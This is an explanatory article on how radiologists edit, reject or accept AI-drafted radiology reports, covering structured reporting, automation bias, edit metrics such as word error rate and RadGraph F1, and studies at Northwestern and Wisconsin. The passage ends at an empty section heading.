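# Why radiologists reject or rewrite correct AI-drafted reports, and when they accept wrong ones

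## How a radiology report is written and where an AI draft enters

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, writes a radiology report to tell the doctor who requested a scan what it shows. The report has two main parts. The findings describe the images, often organ by organ, and the impression gives a short conclusion. Until recently, a person wrote both. AI systems built on large language models, the software behind chatbots, can now produce a draft of one or both, as prose or as a prefilled form. The radiologist then checks the draft, edits it and signs the report.

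Radiologists rewrite many AI drafts that contain no clinical error, and sign some that do. They had been editing prewritten text, and arguing about it, for years before AI, and knowing that history makes both habits easier to understand.

### From the images to the signature

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides a radiology department's work into nine stages, from ordering an examination to following up with the patient. Interpreting the images is the seventh stage and reporting is the eighth, but in practice the two largely overlap. The radiologist opens the images, reads the referring doctor's question, compares any earlier scans, and dictates the findings while looking. Speech recognition software turns the dictation into text, though some radiologists type instead. The radiologist then composes the impression, reads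 over the whole report and signs it.

The physician who signs a radiology report is responsible for it. The American College of Radiology (ACR) requires the interpreting physician to produce and archive a final report after every examination, wherever it takes place. It also excludes interpretation, even preliminary interpretation, from the role of technologists, nurses and other non-physician staff. Under these rules, the physician remains responsible for the report when an AI drafts it.

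Few radiologists dictate every word. Dictation software has long offered macros, which Radiology Business' *Structured for Success* describes as prompts of one or two words that fill a field with stored sentences or whole paragraphs. A template is a whole prewritten report, often for a normal examination, in which the radiologist changes the lines that do not fit the patient. Some templates belong to a department and some to one person. In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, in South Africa, 88.9% of trainees used departmental templates but only 40% of consultants did, and the rest preferred their own structure. Most of the trainees learned structure by reading colleagues' reports, and 83.3% had never had a formal lecture on it. These findings come from one hospital, but they suggest that radiologists first imitate their colleagues' reports and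 then adjust their own style over years.

Structured reporting replaces some of that freedom with a form. Nobel, van Geel and Robben (2021), in *Structured reporting in radiology*, distinguish two levels. In a structured layout, the radiologist reports within a fixed template or checklist, sometimes with a line for each organ. With structured content, the radiologist picks entries from drop-down menus or clicks through a decision tree, and the software assembles the text. Of the 63 studies they reviewed, 44 concerned layout and 19 content. Most compared a form with free text, and many found that reports were more complete with the form, but Nobel and colleagues rated the evidence as low overall. They gave their highest grade to a single trial, which tested a point-and-click system for MRI reports in possible stroke and found no improvement in accuracy or completeness.

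### A standardisation programme from before AI drafting

The best documented attempt to put a whole department on shared templates took place at Cincinnati Children's Hospital between 2009 and 2011. *Implementation of structured reporting in clinical routine*, an account of seven years at another institution, notes that the older American programmes would now count as standardised reporting, which depends more on shared text than on software. But the disputes in Cincinnati were about who decides how a radiologist words a report, and AI drafts have raised that question again.

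David Larson, who led the programme, said in Radiology Business' *The Future of Radiology Reports* that many of the 36 radiologists felt that "to standardize was to take away a lot of their autonomy". His colleague Alexander Towbin argued in Diagnostic Imaging's *Implementing Standardized Radiology Reports* (2014) that each radiologist may report well, but if two of them word the same thing differently, the doctor reading their reports cannot know that they mean the same. When Larson and his colleagues published their results in the journal *Radiology* in 2013, they judged that persuading a large group to agree might be harder than the technology, according to Health Imaging's *The key to a successful standardized structured reporting program*.

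According to Towbin, the department persuaded its radiologists partly by first installing generic standard reports that nobody much liked, which gave them a reason to want better ones. Each division then wrote templates for its own examinations, and a committee edited them. AuntMinnie's *Consensus is key when developing structured report templates* describes disputes over points as small as whether to report the left side before the right, or whether to describe the kidneys one at a time or together. The editors also cut back filler such as "is seen" and "no definite". They sent the edited templates in batches to everyone who would dictate with them, answered all the comments, and circulated the text again if it changed.

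Once a template was in force, the dictation software opened it automatically for the matching examination. Towbin acknowledged that deleting the prefilled text took more trouble than using it. There was also a small bonus, which the department earned together or not at all. Auditors looked for reports that departed from the templates and asked why. Sometimes the radiologist's wording was better, and the committee changed the template. Radiologists who deviated often and without cause were told to conform for the good of the department. Larson's team did let radiologists dictate abnormal findings as they saw fit. This was probably the most important concession, because radiologists show their judgement in how they report abnormal findings.

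Within two years, templates covered 94% of the department's studies, and every report in the final audit followed the standard format. Most of the radiologists came to prefer the templates and believed that they worked faster with them. Most of this account comes from the project's leaders, who had not measured productivity, so the radiologists' belief is only weak evidence that the templates saved time. Many referring doctors did not notice that the reports had changed.

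Prefilled text also made it possible for radiologists to sign a false statement they never wrote, by leaving a standard normal sentence in the report of an abnormal scan. C. Matthew Hawkins, then a trainee in the department, and his colleagues checked 644 of the structured reports and found errors in 37%, according to AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate*. About half of the errors were in grammar or punctuation. Non-grammatical errors had fallen by 16% compared with an earlier, less developed set of templates, largely because radiologists left in fewer template sentences that altered the meaning.

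In 2009 Jan Bosmans, a Belgian radiologist, and his colleagues asked a focus group of radiologists from several countries about structured reporting. AuntMinnieEurope's *What radiologists think about structured reporting* (2012) summarises their answers, though ten people in a vendor's advisory group are a thin sample. The participants doubted that a department could agree on content. They feared that forms would slow them down and draw their eyes from the images, and they tended to think their own methods were best. They thought many of these objections would disappear if they could keep dictating freely while a computer arranged the result, which is close to what a language model now does.

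### Three kinds of draft

An AI system can enter this process at several points, and what the radiologist has to check depends on which. If the system writes a full report from the images alone, the radiologist must compare every sentence with the scan and search the scan for anything the draft omits. If the radiologist dictates the findings and the system writes only the impression, the radiologist has already looked at the images and can compare the impression with the findings just dictated. If software enters findings or measurements in the fixed fields of a form, the radiologist confirms or changes each item. A finding for which the form has no field is harder to spot than an empty field.

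All three differ from the Cincinnati templates, which used the same sentences every time, because an AI draft contains new claims about one patient. The radiologists knew the template sentences and had had a say in them, but no radiologist can know what an AI draft says without reading it.

Results from one kind of draft do not carry over to another. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies and separated three tasks: generating reports from images, writing impressions from findings, and helping with drafting or structuring. In one brain MRI study they cite, AI assistance shortened reading from 61 to 53 seconds, while drafted impressions increased both editing time and the amount of text changed. Huang and colleagues did not average results across studies because they could not find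 two studies with comparable tasks and usable data for any outcome. They judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias.

### Four outcomes

A draft is either correct or wrong, and the radiologist either keeps its content or changes it. For example, a chest radiograph might show a small left pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung.

| Outcome | The draft | The signed report |
|---|---|---|
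| Correct draft kept | "Small left pleural effusion." | "Small left pleural effusion." |
| Correct draft changed: style edit | "A small left pleural effusion is seen." | "Small left pleural effusion." |
| Correct draft changed: content edit | "Small left pleural effusion." | "No pleural effusion." |
| Wrong draft corrected | "No pleural effusion." | "Small left pleural effusion." |
| Wrong draft signed | "No pleural effusion." | "No pleural effusion." |

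A style edit changes the wording, order, length or format of a report but not its clinical meaning. Its drawback is the time it takes the radiologist. A content edit changes what the referring doctor learns about the patient. When the draft was correct, a content edit can do harm, as in the table, where the radiologist has deleted a real finding. It can also help the referring doctor, as when a radiologist adds "unchanged since the previous radiograph" to the correct sentence about the effusion. Researchers who count content edits as corrections of AI errors will therefore overstate how often the system was wrong.

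Style and content can be hard to separate. *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization* comes from a department that began in 2016 to discourage words such as "prominent" and "accentuated" because it thought they made reports sound less certain. If a radiologist there deleted "prominent" from a draft's description of a blood vessel, readers could disagree about whether the edit only tidied the sentence or also removed a hint of an abnormality.

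Simple measures of editing do not distinguish changes in wording from changes in meaning. Word error rate is the number of words substituted, added or deleted between the draft and the final text, divided by the number of words in the draft. Deleting "is seen" therefore counts as two edits, while changing "left" to "right" counts as one.

Drafts can also be wrong in two ways. Huang and colleagues call a missing clinically relevant finding an omission error and an unsupported or invented finding a commission error. The radiologist can check an invented finding against the images, but nothing in the draft points to a missing one. The radiologist may also edit the prose heavily and leave the error in place. "Accepted unchanged" means signed, or judged fit to sign, without any edit. It therefore covers only some of the wrong drafts that reach a patient's record, and it also covers correct drafts.

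### Complacency, bias and aversion

Psychologists named two ways people misuse automated advice long before radiologists had AI drafts to edit. Automation complacency is checking a system's output too little because the system is usually right. Automation bias is following a suggestion that is wrong, or missing what the suggestion omits. The two overlap, but complacency refers to the checking and bias to the decision that results from it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues draw the distinction slightly differently in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They also study the first time an aid fails after a long run of being right.

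*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments from before AI drafting, traces both complacency and automation bias to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A radiologist with a long worklist and a ringing telephone works in much the same conditions. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not overcome it. The review also found that automation bias persists despite training and instructions, and affects both individuals and teams. If this holds for radiology, reminding radiologists to read each draft carefully will not help much.

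Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named it and tested one cause in five studies. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and learned the true result after each. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide a cash bonus. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen it make mistakes chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same error.

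The same three researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. If this applies to radiologists, they may need to edit some correct drafts to be willing to use them, and a tool that locked its text might drive them away. But the participants in the 2015 paper were mostly students and online workers making forecasts, whereas radiologists are trained for their task and could lose their licence. Evidence from radiologists themselves, both on correct suggestions they overruled and on wrong ones they accepted, therefore has to carry more weight.

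One radiologist can show complacency, automation bias and aversion in a single afternoon. Suppose the AI drafts for chest radiographs have been right for weeks. Late in a heavy list, she only glances at each draft, which is complacency, and signs one that omits a small nodule, which is automation bias. The next patient has had a fall, and the draft correctly reports a rib fracture. She remembers a draft from last month that reported a rib fracture that was not there, so she deletes the finding after a short look, which is aversion. Her trust varies with the finding, the workload and the last error she remembers, so it would be a mistake to say that she trusts the system too much or too little in general. A warning that makes her more suspicious of every draft might help her catch the nodule but also lead her to delete more correctly reported fractures.

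### Who decides that a draft is correct

Sorting drafts into these outcomes requires someone to tell a correct draft from a wrong one. This is fairly easy for some sentences, such as one saying that an effusion is on the left. It is harder for a whole report, because radiologists disagree about what a correct report must include.

*Use and Perceptions of Oncology CT Structured Reports* surveyed radiologists in Australia and New Zealand and found no universally agreed way to write the conclusion of a report on a cancer patient's follow-up scan. Seventy per cent used subjective descriptions and 42% used terms from RECIST, a set of criteria for measuring how tumours respond to treatment; respondents could give more than one answer. A smaller group gave the percentage change in the summed diameters of the tumours, the most objective of these methods. A radiologist used to one convention may want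 to rewrite a conclusion drafted by an AI system trained on another, even if neither has made a mistake about the patient.

Payers' rules can also affect what counts as a complete report. Radiology Business reports that coders at NYU Langone Medical Center in New York had to classify almost 10% of its complete abdominal ultrasound examinations as "limited". A complete examination requires a description of eight structures, including the pancreas and the aorta, and omitting one can reduce the payment. If an AI draft described seven normal structures but omitted a normal aorta, it would not mislead a doctor about the patient's health, but the radiologist would still have to add the aorta to meet the requirement.

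Report preferences also differ by profession. Kelsch, Saon and colleagues found in *Discrepant Reporting Style Preferences* that the largest share of radiologists, 41%, preferred unstructured reports, while 51% of other doctors preferred structured ones with full standard statements. Emergency physicians mostly wanted a structured report with as few of those statements as possible. In *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, by contrast, 15 of 18 radiologists rated a structured report with a standard vocabulary "very clear", and only one gave the free-text version that rating. These radiologists were on the panel developing the structured template, so they could be expected to favor it.

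Every study of AI drafts has to choose how to judge whether a draft is correct. It can rely on the radiologist who signs the report, a panel of specialists who do not know where the text came from, or an older report that serves as the reference. If the signing radiologist is the judge, the study may count a matter of taste as an error, and it counts a draft as correct when the radiologist overlooks an error in it. A panel avoids the second problem only if its members review the images.

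## Northwestern Medicine: how much of each live draft radiologists changed

Measuring how much radiologists change each AI draft avoids some of the argument over what counts as correct. Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital health system in the Chicago area, saved both the AI draft and the signed report for nearly 12,000 radiographs between November 2023 and April 2024. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions and measured how long the radiologists took. The researchers knew of no earlier published prospective evaluation of AI drafting in live radiology practice. (They are a separate team from Huang, Zhu and Ni, who wrote the 2026 review.)

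### A template with the draft already in it

When an X-ray examination ended, a server collected the images and a few lines of clinical information from the hospital's electronic records, and the model wrote a draft, typically within three seconds. The draft was available through a template in PowerScribe, the reporting software that the radiologists already used. Radiologists could select the template and then check and edit the draft, or they could write the report as before.

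The model received the current images, one earlier examination for comparison, and a short text prompt. The prompt gave the type of examination, the reason for it, the type of the earlier examination, the time between the two, and the name of the radiologist who would read the images. Because the model was trained on the hospital's past reports, it could use the name to predict which phrases that radiologist prefers. Researchers drafting PET impressions tested this kind of imitation more directly. A 2025 Northwestern University press release, *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before*, describes the drafts as "95% complete" and written in the radiologist's own style.

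The hospital introduced the template in stages, so only some radiologists had it. Huang and colleagues included those who had used it for at least ten reports without a trainee's help. That left 12 people reading chest radiographs and 15 reading other radiographs, mostly of bones and joints. The 12 chest readers produced 9,791 reports in total, but the median reader produced only 202, so the six busiest must have written at least 87% of them. The figures for chest radiographs therefore mostly describe six radiologists who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

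For comparison, the team took the same radiologists' most recent reports from before they first used the template, matched for chest and other radiographs. The comparison covered 11,980 reports with a draft and 11,980 without.

### Time, peer review and corrections

Radiologists took an average of 159.8 seconds to document a radiograph with a draft and 189.2 seconds without one, a saving of 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the saving could plausibly have been as small as 8 seconds or as large as 51. Leaving out any one radiologist made little difference to the estimate. Huang and colleagues also put the total saving at just over 63 hours. Divided among 11,980 reports, that is about 19 seconds each, which is probably closer to the average saving on the reports radiologists actually wrote. The 29.4-second figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for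 the radiologist and the type of radiograph.

Radiologists from the same sections who did not use the template showed no detectable change over the period, which makes it less likely that the whole department had become faster. But the radiologists chose when to use a draft, while the earlier reports were consecutive. If they tended to use the template for simple images, those images account for some of the time saved. The team did check that the two sets of reports covered similar parts of the body, and it called for further experimental evidence because the drafts were not assigned at random.

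Radiologists rated 800 finished reports without knowing who had written them or whether the writer had used a draft. Half the reports were for chest radiographs, and half of each type had started as drafts. Each report received a clinical score, which ranged from disagreement with most of the report to agreement that it reported all findings appropriately, and a second score for wording and format. Neither score differed significantly between reports written with and without a draft, though the difference in wording and format came close (P = .06). The raters all gave the same clinical score to only 61.4% of the reports, which would make a small difference hard to detect.

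The radiologists later added corrections, called addenda, to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. This is weaker evidence than the blinded ratings because the count includes only mistakes that somebody noticed after the radiologist signed the report.

Both comparisons are of finished reports. They suggest that the radiologists, working with the drafts, produced reports about as good as before, but they don't show how many drafts were wrong when the radiologists opened them.

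### What the word error rate counts

Word error rate, the number of word edits per word of the draft, measured editing directly. The median was 0.31 for chest radiographs, with the middle half of reports between 0.16 and 0.60. For other radiographs, the median was 0.63, with the middle half between 0.40 and 0.85. On a 50-word draft, these medians correspond to about 15 and 31 word edits.

Those are large numbers for a draft that is supposedly 95% complete. Both claims can be true if "complete" refers to the findings a report needs, because a draft can contain nearly all of them in words the radiologist does not want. But nobody can tell from a word error rate whether this is what happened. Take a draft of ten words:

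"No focal consolidation. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal."

Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air, as in pneumonia. A radiologist who likes shorter reports might change the draft to "No consolidation or effusion. Normal heart size." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, this takes six edits. The radiologist deletes "focal", replaces the second "No" with "or", deletes "pleural", adds "normal" before "heart", and deletes "is" and the final "normal". The word error rate is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, but the referring doctor learns the same thing about the patient from either version.

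Suppose instead that the radiologist sees a small effusion and replaces the second "No" with "Small". This single edit gives a word error rate of only 0.1, but it reverses a finding. A department that looked for the system's mistakes by reading the reports with the highest word error rates first would reach the harmless example before this one.

Reordering a draft can also raise the rate, even when every word is kept. Swapping the first two sentences of the example takes four edits. The rate can also exceed 1. If a draft consists of "No acute findings" and the radiologist adds a six-word sentence about an old fracture, that makes six edits on three words, or a rate of 2.0. A short draft can therefore look worse than a long one that needed the same addition.

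This makes the gap between chest and other radiographs hard to interpret. The model may have been worse at reading bones, or the radiologists may have described them less uniformly. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the time saved differed between the two types. One possible reason is that large edits can be quick, since a radiologist can delete a sentence or replace a whole passage with a stored phrase. There were also far fewer non-chest reports (2,189), so the study could have missed a real difference.

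### Comparing clinical content

RadGraph is a program that picks out the clinical terms in a chest radiograph report and the relations between them, for instance that an effusion is absent. RadGraph F1 measures how far two reports agree on these items. In its simplest form:

F1 = 2 × items in both reports ÷ (items in the first + items in the second)

Identical sets of items score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. Counted by hand, without the relations between terms, the example draft has seven items: focal, consolidation (absent), pleural, effusion (absent), heart, size and normal. The shorter rewrite keeps five of them and adds none, so it scores 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. The version with the small effusion has eight items, and six match the draft. The other two are "small", which is new, and the effusion, which changed from absent to present, so this version scores 12 ÷ 15, or 0.80.

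| Signed version of the draft | Word error rate | F1 by hand count | Clinical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No pleural effusion. No focal consolidation. Heart size is normal." | 0.4 | 1.00 | None |
| "No consolidation or effusion. Normal heart size." | 0.6 | 0.83 | None |
| "No focal consolidation. Small pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." | 0.1 | 0.80 | Effusion now present |

Comparing content removes the penalty for changed word order and correctly gives the reversed finding the lowest score. But the harmless rewrite scores almost as low, because it omits two words the reader doesn't need. Huang and colleagues calculated RadGraph F1 between drafts and edited reports, but their article does not give the values. To interpret them, a reader would also need to know how much of each shortfall came from wording.

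Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, measured how large that share can be. Researchers usually score a drafting model by comparing its reports with reference reports that radiologists wrote earlier. Jeong's team had a language model rewrite the references for chest radiographs in other plausible styles. Some versions listed every normal finding, some listed only the abnormalities, and others changed the layout, terminology, level of anatomical detail or wording of doubt. Radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and judged 89.4% equivalent and another 9.4% different only in ways that would not affect treatment.

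The team then scored nine drafting models against both sets of references. RadGraph F1 was among the measures that changed most between the two sets, because it counts only exact matches between terms. A model that reports a normal "cardiomediastinal silhouette" loses credit against a reference that separately describes the heart and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest). In one example, a generated report missed an old granuloma (a small area of scarring) but correctly reported no other abnormality of the pleura (the lining around the lungs). On GREEN, which uses a language model as the judge, the report scored 0.833 against the original reference but 0 against a shorter one that radiologists had accepted as equivalent.

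Changes in style alone also changed the models' ranking. On one widely used collection of chest radiographs, Libra ranked first and CheXOne third under RadCliQ-v1, a measure that combines several others. When the reference reports left out most of the normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second.

Jeong and colleagues compared generated reports with references that somebody else had written, whereas radiologists at Northwestern started from the draft itself. An edited draft usually keeps some of its original wording, so style may distort the comparison less. But style can still affect the score, so a low score could mean that the radiologist corrected the draft or only condensed it. CRIMSON, the most stable measure Jeong and colleagues tested, also uses a language model to score reports and excludes normal findings, where many differences of style occur. They recommend that a hospital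 evaluating a system for its own use choose references that follow local conventions, since following those conventions may be part of what makes a report good.

### The edits and refusals that went uncounted

Huang and colleagues do not divide the edits into style and content, but they do compare drafts with signed reports on one finding, unexpected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). For some weeks they ran a program that searched the drafts for it without showing the alerts to doctors. They later found 33 radiographs that met the program's criteria, on which a radiologist had reported a pneumothorax and notified the patient's doctors. The program had flagged 24 of them. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

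Changing "no significant pneumothorax" to "small pneumothorax" takes two word edits. In a 50-word report, that is a word error rate of 0.04, and three-quarters of the chest drafts had rates well above that. Yet in these cases the finding was important enough for a call. Someone would have to read the edits to find ones like this.

The results also don't show how often radiologists left a draft unopened. The 11,980 reports written with drafts are about 4% of the study's 299,164 radiographs, but this share doesn't measure refusal, because most radiologists may never have had the template and the analysis excluded any report that a trainee had helped to write. The hospital's database recorded when radiologists used a draft, so Northwestern could in principle have counted how often those who had the template chose not to use it. A radiologist who sees a few poor drafts and stops selecting the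 template no longer contributes to the word error rate. If the worst drafts led radiologists to stop using the template, the published medians are too low for the system as a whole.

A department that wanted to know more would have to log refusals and the meaning of each edit.

### How much attending radiologists change residents' drafts

Huang and colleagues compare checking an AI draft to an older routine in teaching hospitals. A resident, a doctor in specialist training, writes a preliminary report, and an attending radiologist, the senior doctor responsible, edits and signs it. Whether 0.31 is a lot depends partly on how much attendings change residents' reports.

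Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, tracked changes to 78,625 preliminary reports at University Hospital Basel. The reports averaged 131 words, of which an average of 4.1 were added or deleted. For radiographs, the senior radiologists changed about one word in every four reports. At Northwestern, a typical 50-word chest draft would have needed about 15 word edits.

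The comparison exaggerates the difference. In Basel, the resident had usually reviewed the case with an attending and corrected the report before the researchers began counting changes. The researchers ignored common words such as "the" and "a" and treated different forms of a German word as the same word. Chest radiograph reports there used structured templates with prefilled normal findings, which left less free text to change. The number of changes also varied by subspecialty. Neuroradiologists made 9.2 per report, which the researchers thought might partly reflect proofreading habits. Still, the gap is very large, and these differences may not explain all of it.

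Basel's senior radiologists most often changed the words "right", "left", "one" and "none". The last two are "eine" and "keine" in German, which speech recognition easily confuses. Changing any of these words barely affects the word error rate.

Other studies have rated how serious the changes were. MacAvaney, Cohan and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Significant Discrepancies in Clinical Reports*, used 3,368 reports by residents at a large urban hospital, which attendings had labelled while revising them. The attending fully agreed with the resident's assessment in 81% of the reports, found insignificant errors in 12%, subtle but important errors in 6% and obvious errors in 1%. The sample may overstate how common errors are, because it includes only weeks when a resident had at least one discrepancy. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* found that 16.9% of 7,209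 CT reports changed between the preliminary and final versions, and that 6% of all the reports changed in a clinically important way.

In these two samples, attendings made important corrections to perhaps one in 15 reports written by residents. No equivalent figure exists for the Northwestern drafts. If the team had used the same formula to measure attendings' edits to residents' radiograph reports in the same months, readers could at least have compared the amount of rewriting.

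Even then, people would disagree about which changes were important. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025) compared residents' breast imaging drafts with the attendings' final versions. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, summarised the differences in 5,000 pairs, then estimated that 35% involved unclear descriptions, 32% inconsistent terminology and 28% missing key findings. These figures are rough because the model sorted its own summaries. Eight radiologists and residents also judged 100 pairs themselves, which gives more useful evidence. They agreed fairly well on whether the attending had added or removed a significant finding, but less well on whether a change to a technical description was an error. Some of the 18 attendings teaching in the section gave the size and position of every cyst,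 while others just wrote that both breasts contained benign cysts. A resident could therefore write a report that suited one attending but that another would change heavily.

### A small model and its successors

The Northwestern model was small, with about 211 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The part that processed images had 86 million, and the part that wrote text had 125 million. MedGemma-4B, one of the models Jeong and colleagues tested, has about 4 billion. The 0.31 and 0.63 medians come from one hospital's system in early 2024, and a newer model might need less editing.

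Drafts from a newer model would probably still need some changes. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a drafting model built on a large language model and trained on about 6 million image-report instances. Evaluators judged drafts from its predecessor clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, and even radiologists' own reports only 79.6% of the time. No regulator has cleared either version for patient care.

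Companies have meanwhile deployed newer models on a far larger scale. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (2026) claims that models from the company's research lab, working under a research protocol, had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by late October 2026, at more than 37,000 a day. These vendor figures count every draft produced, whether the radiologist signs it unchanged or deletes it.

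Later results from Northwestern concern speed. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* previewed a conference talk by Jonathan Huang on 52,230 CT examinations, in which AI drafting raised reporting efficiency by nearly a quarter. Northwestern University mentions unpublished gains of up to 80%. Samir Abboud, the health system's chief of emergency radiology and a co-author of the 2025 study, said in Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* that an X-ray report used to take him at least 75 seconds and now takes about 45. He may be faster because the drafts need fewer changes or because he now spends less time checking them, but the reporting times alone don't show which.

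## PET impressions generated in each physician's own style

Some of the rewriting at Northwestern was probably a matter of taste, and drafts in each radiologist's own words might make it unnecessary. Northwestern's model received the radiologist's name so that it could write such drafts. Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023) at the University of Wisconsin built a system around the same idea and asked physicians to rate its drafts in *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*.

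For a PET scan (positron emission tomography), the patient receives an injection of a radioactive tracer, usually a form of sugar called FDG, and the scanner shows where it collects. Many cancers take up a lot of FDG. Radiologists read some of these scans and nuclear medicine specialists read others. Their reports are long, which leaves plenty of room for personal habits. In Wisconsin, the median findings section had 346 words and the median impression had 86. The model wrote only the impression, using the findings and the patient's history but not the images, so a physician could check each draft against findings she had just dictated.

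This is an early result. The preprint dates from September 2023, and the journal version, *Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, appeared in April 2024. The largest models in the study had about 7 billion parameters. The team left out GPT-4, then the best-known large model, because of concerns about data ownership and because they could not train it on their own reports.

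### How a name changes the draft

Tie and colleagues collected 37,370 reports that 65 physicians wrote between 2010 and 2022. They used 31,370 for training, 2,000 for tuning and 4,000 for testing. They added one token, a unit of text that the model processes as a single item, to each report. The token was an ordinary first name, such as "Robert" or "William", that stood for the physician who had dictated the report. Their list of names covers the 27 physicians with more than 100 reports each, whose totals ranged from 103 to 7,184. The four busiest physicians wrote 57% of the collection.

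In training, the model received the type of scan, the code name, the findings and the patient's history. It then had to predict the impression that the physician had really dictated, one word at a time, with the correct earlier words in view. Training adjusted the model to increase this sum over all the words of all the impressions:

log P(next word | scan type, name, findings, history, earlier words)

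If two physicians describe the same findings differently, the physician's code name helps the model predict the next words, so the model learns to rely on it. When the system drafts a new impression, it inserts the code name of the physician who will sign. Replacing that one token can change the whole impression, even if the findings stay the same.

In an invented example, the findings describe a 1.4 cm nodule in the upper lobe of the right lung with intense uptake, no abnormal lymph nodes, and a 1 cm nodule in the left adrenal gland that shows no uptake and has not changed in three years. Anna writes long impressions and Ben writes short ones.

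| Name in the input | Draft impression |
|---|---|
| Anna | "1. FDG PET/CT demonstrates a 1.4 cm right upper lobe nodule with intense uptake, suspicious for primary lung cancer. 2. No evidence of spread to lymph nodes. 3. Stable 1 cm left adrenal nodule without uptake, most likely benign." |
| Ben | "Right upper lobe nodule suspicious for lung cancer. No nodal disease." |

The model might give "FDG" an 80% probability of being the first word when Anna's name is in the input, but only 2% when Ben's is. The model also predicts where the impression ends. After "No nodal disease", it predicts that Ben would stop and Anna would go on to the adrenal nodule. The same predictions determine the impression's length, layout and vocabulary, and what it leaves out.

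### Picking PEGASUS from twelve models

The team trained twelve language models in this way and needed to choose one for physicians to rate. Nobody could read 4,000 impressions from each, so the team looked for an automatic measure whose scores agreed with physicians' scores. One physician scored drafts from four of the models for 200 reports, and the team compared those scores with the results of 30 measures.

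The two best metrics were versions of BARTScore and PEGASUSScore trained on PET reports. Their rank correlations with the physician's scores were 0.568 and 0.563, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A second physician scored 20 of the cases, and those scores had a correlation of 0.654 with the first physician's. RadGraph, which compares clinical terms, reached only 0.384. This is consistent with the trouble Jeong and colleagues later had with RadGraph when only the style of a report changed.

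The two best measures, BARTScore and PEGASUSScore, use a language model to estimate how probable one text is, given another. Based on these scores, the team chose PEGASUS, a summarising model that Google had released. The comparison was somewhat circular, because the top-scoring model on each measure was the one the measure was built from. But PEGASUS was only 0.01 behind BART on BARTScore, so the choice was reasonable. Two larger models, LLaMA and Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters each, scored well below PEGASUS, though the team had retrained only a small part of them to save computing power.

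### What the physicians preferred

Three physicians then reviewed 24 cases each, 12 they had dictated themselves and 12 their colleagues had dictated. For each case they scored the original impression and the PEGASUS draft. PEGASUS wrote each draft in the style of the physician who had dictated the case, so the reviewers saw drafts in their own style only for their own cases. Nobody told them who had dictated each case, but they may well have recognised their own phrases.

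The main score rated each impression's usefulness as a first draft. A 5 meant the impression needed no changes, a 4 minor changes and a 3 moderate changes. Anything lower was unacceptable. Readers found 32 of the 36 own-style drafts (89%) acceptable, along with 28 of the 36 drafts for colleagues' cases (78%). Only 20 of the 72 drafts (28%) received a 5.

| Impression | Mean utility (out of 5) | 95% interval |
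|---|---|---|
| Reader's own, dictated | 4.75 | 4.58–4.89 |
| PEGASUS draft in the reader's own style | 4.08 | 3.72–4.42 |
| Colleague's, dictated | 4.03 | 3.69–4.33 |

The first and last rows involve no AI. Colleagues had dictated these impressions for real patients, yet the average reader would have made minor changes to them. The gap of 0.72 points is the study's best measure of how strongly physicians prefer their own way of writing. It probably also reflects a few real disagreements about the patient and some loyalty to a text the reader recognised.

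PEGASUS drafts and colleagues' impressions received almost the same average score, but they lost points for different reasons. Colleagues' impressions lost points mostly for style. On a three-point scale, readers gave them 2.50 for clarity and organisation, against 2.92 for their own impressions, and also marked them down for unnecessary findings. The drafts lost points mainly on factual correctness (2.58, against 2.97 for the readers' own impressions) and recommendations (2.69 against 3.00). Readers might have made a similar number of changes to both, but the changes to the drafts mattered more.

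A draft could count as acceptable even when its recommendation differed from the physician's. One patient had been treated for Merkel cell carcinoma, an aggressive skin cancer, and a neck nodule had grown slightly. The physician had written that it might be a metastasis and recommended a biopsy. The draft favoured inflammation after treatment and recommended attention at the next scan. The reader commented that this was too definite but gave the draft a 3, which counts as acceptable. Another draft received a 2 because it reported cancer in the armpit lymph nodes and then stated that there was no distant metastatic disease in the chest, which the reader called a contradiction.

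### What three readers can support

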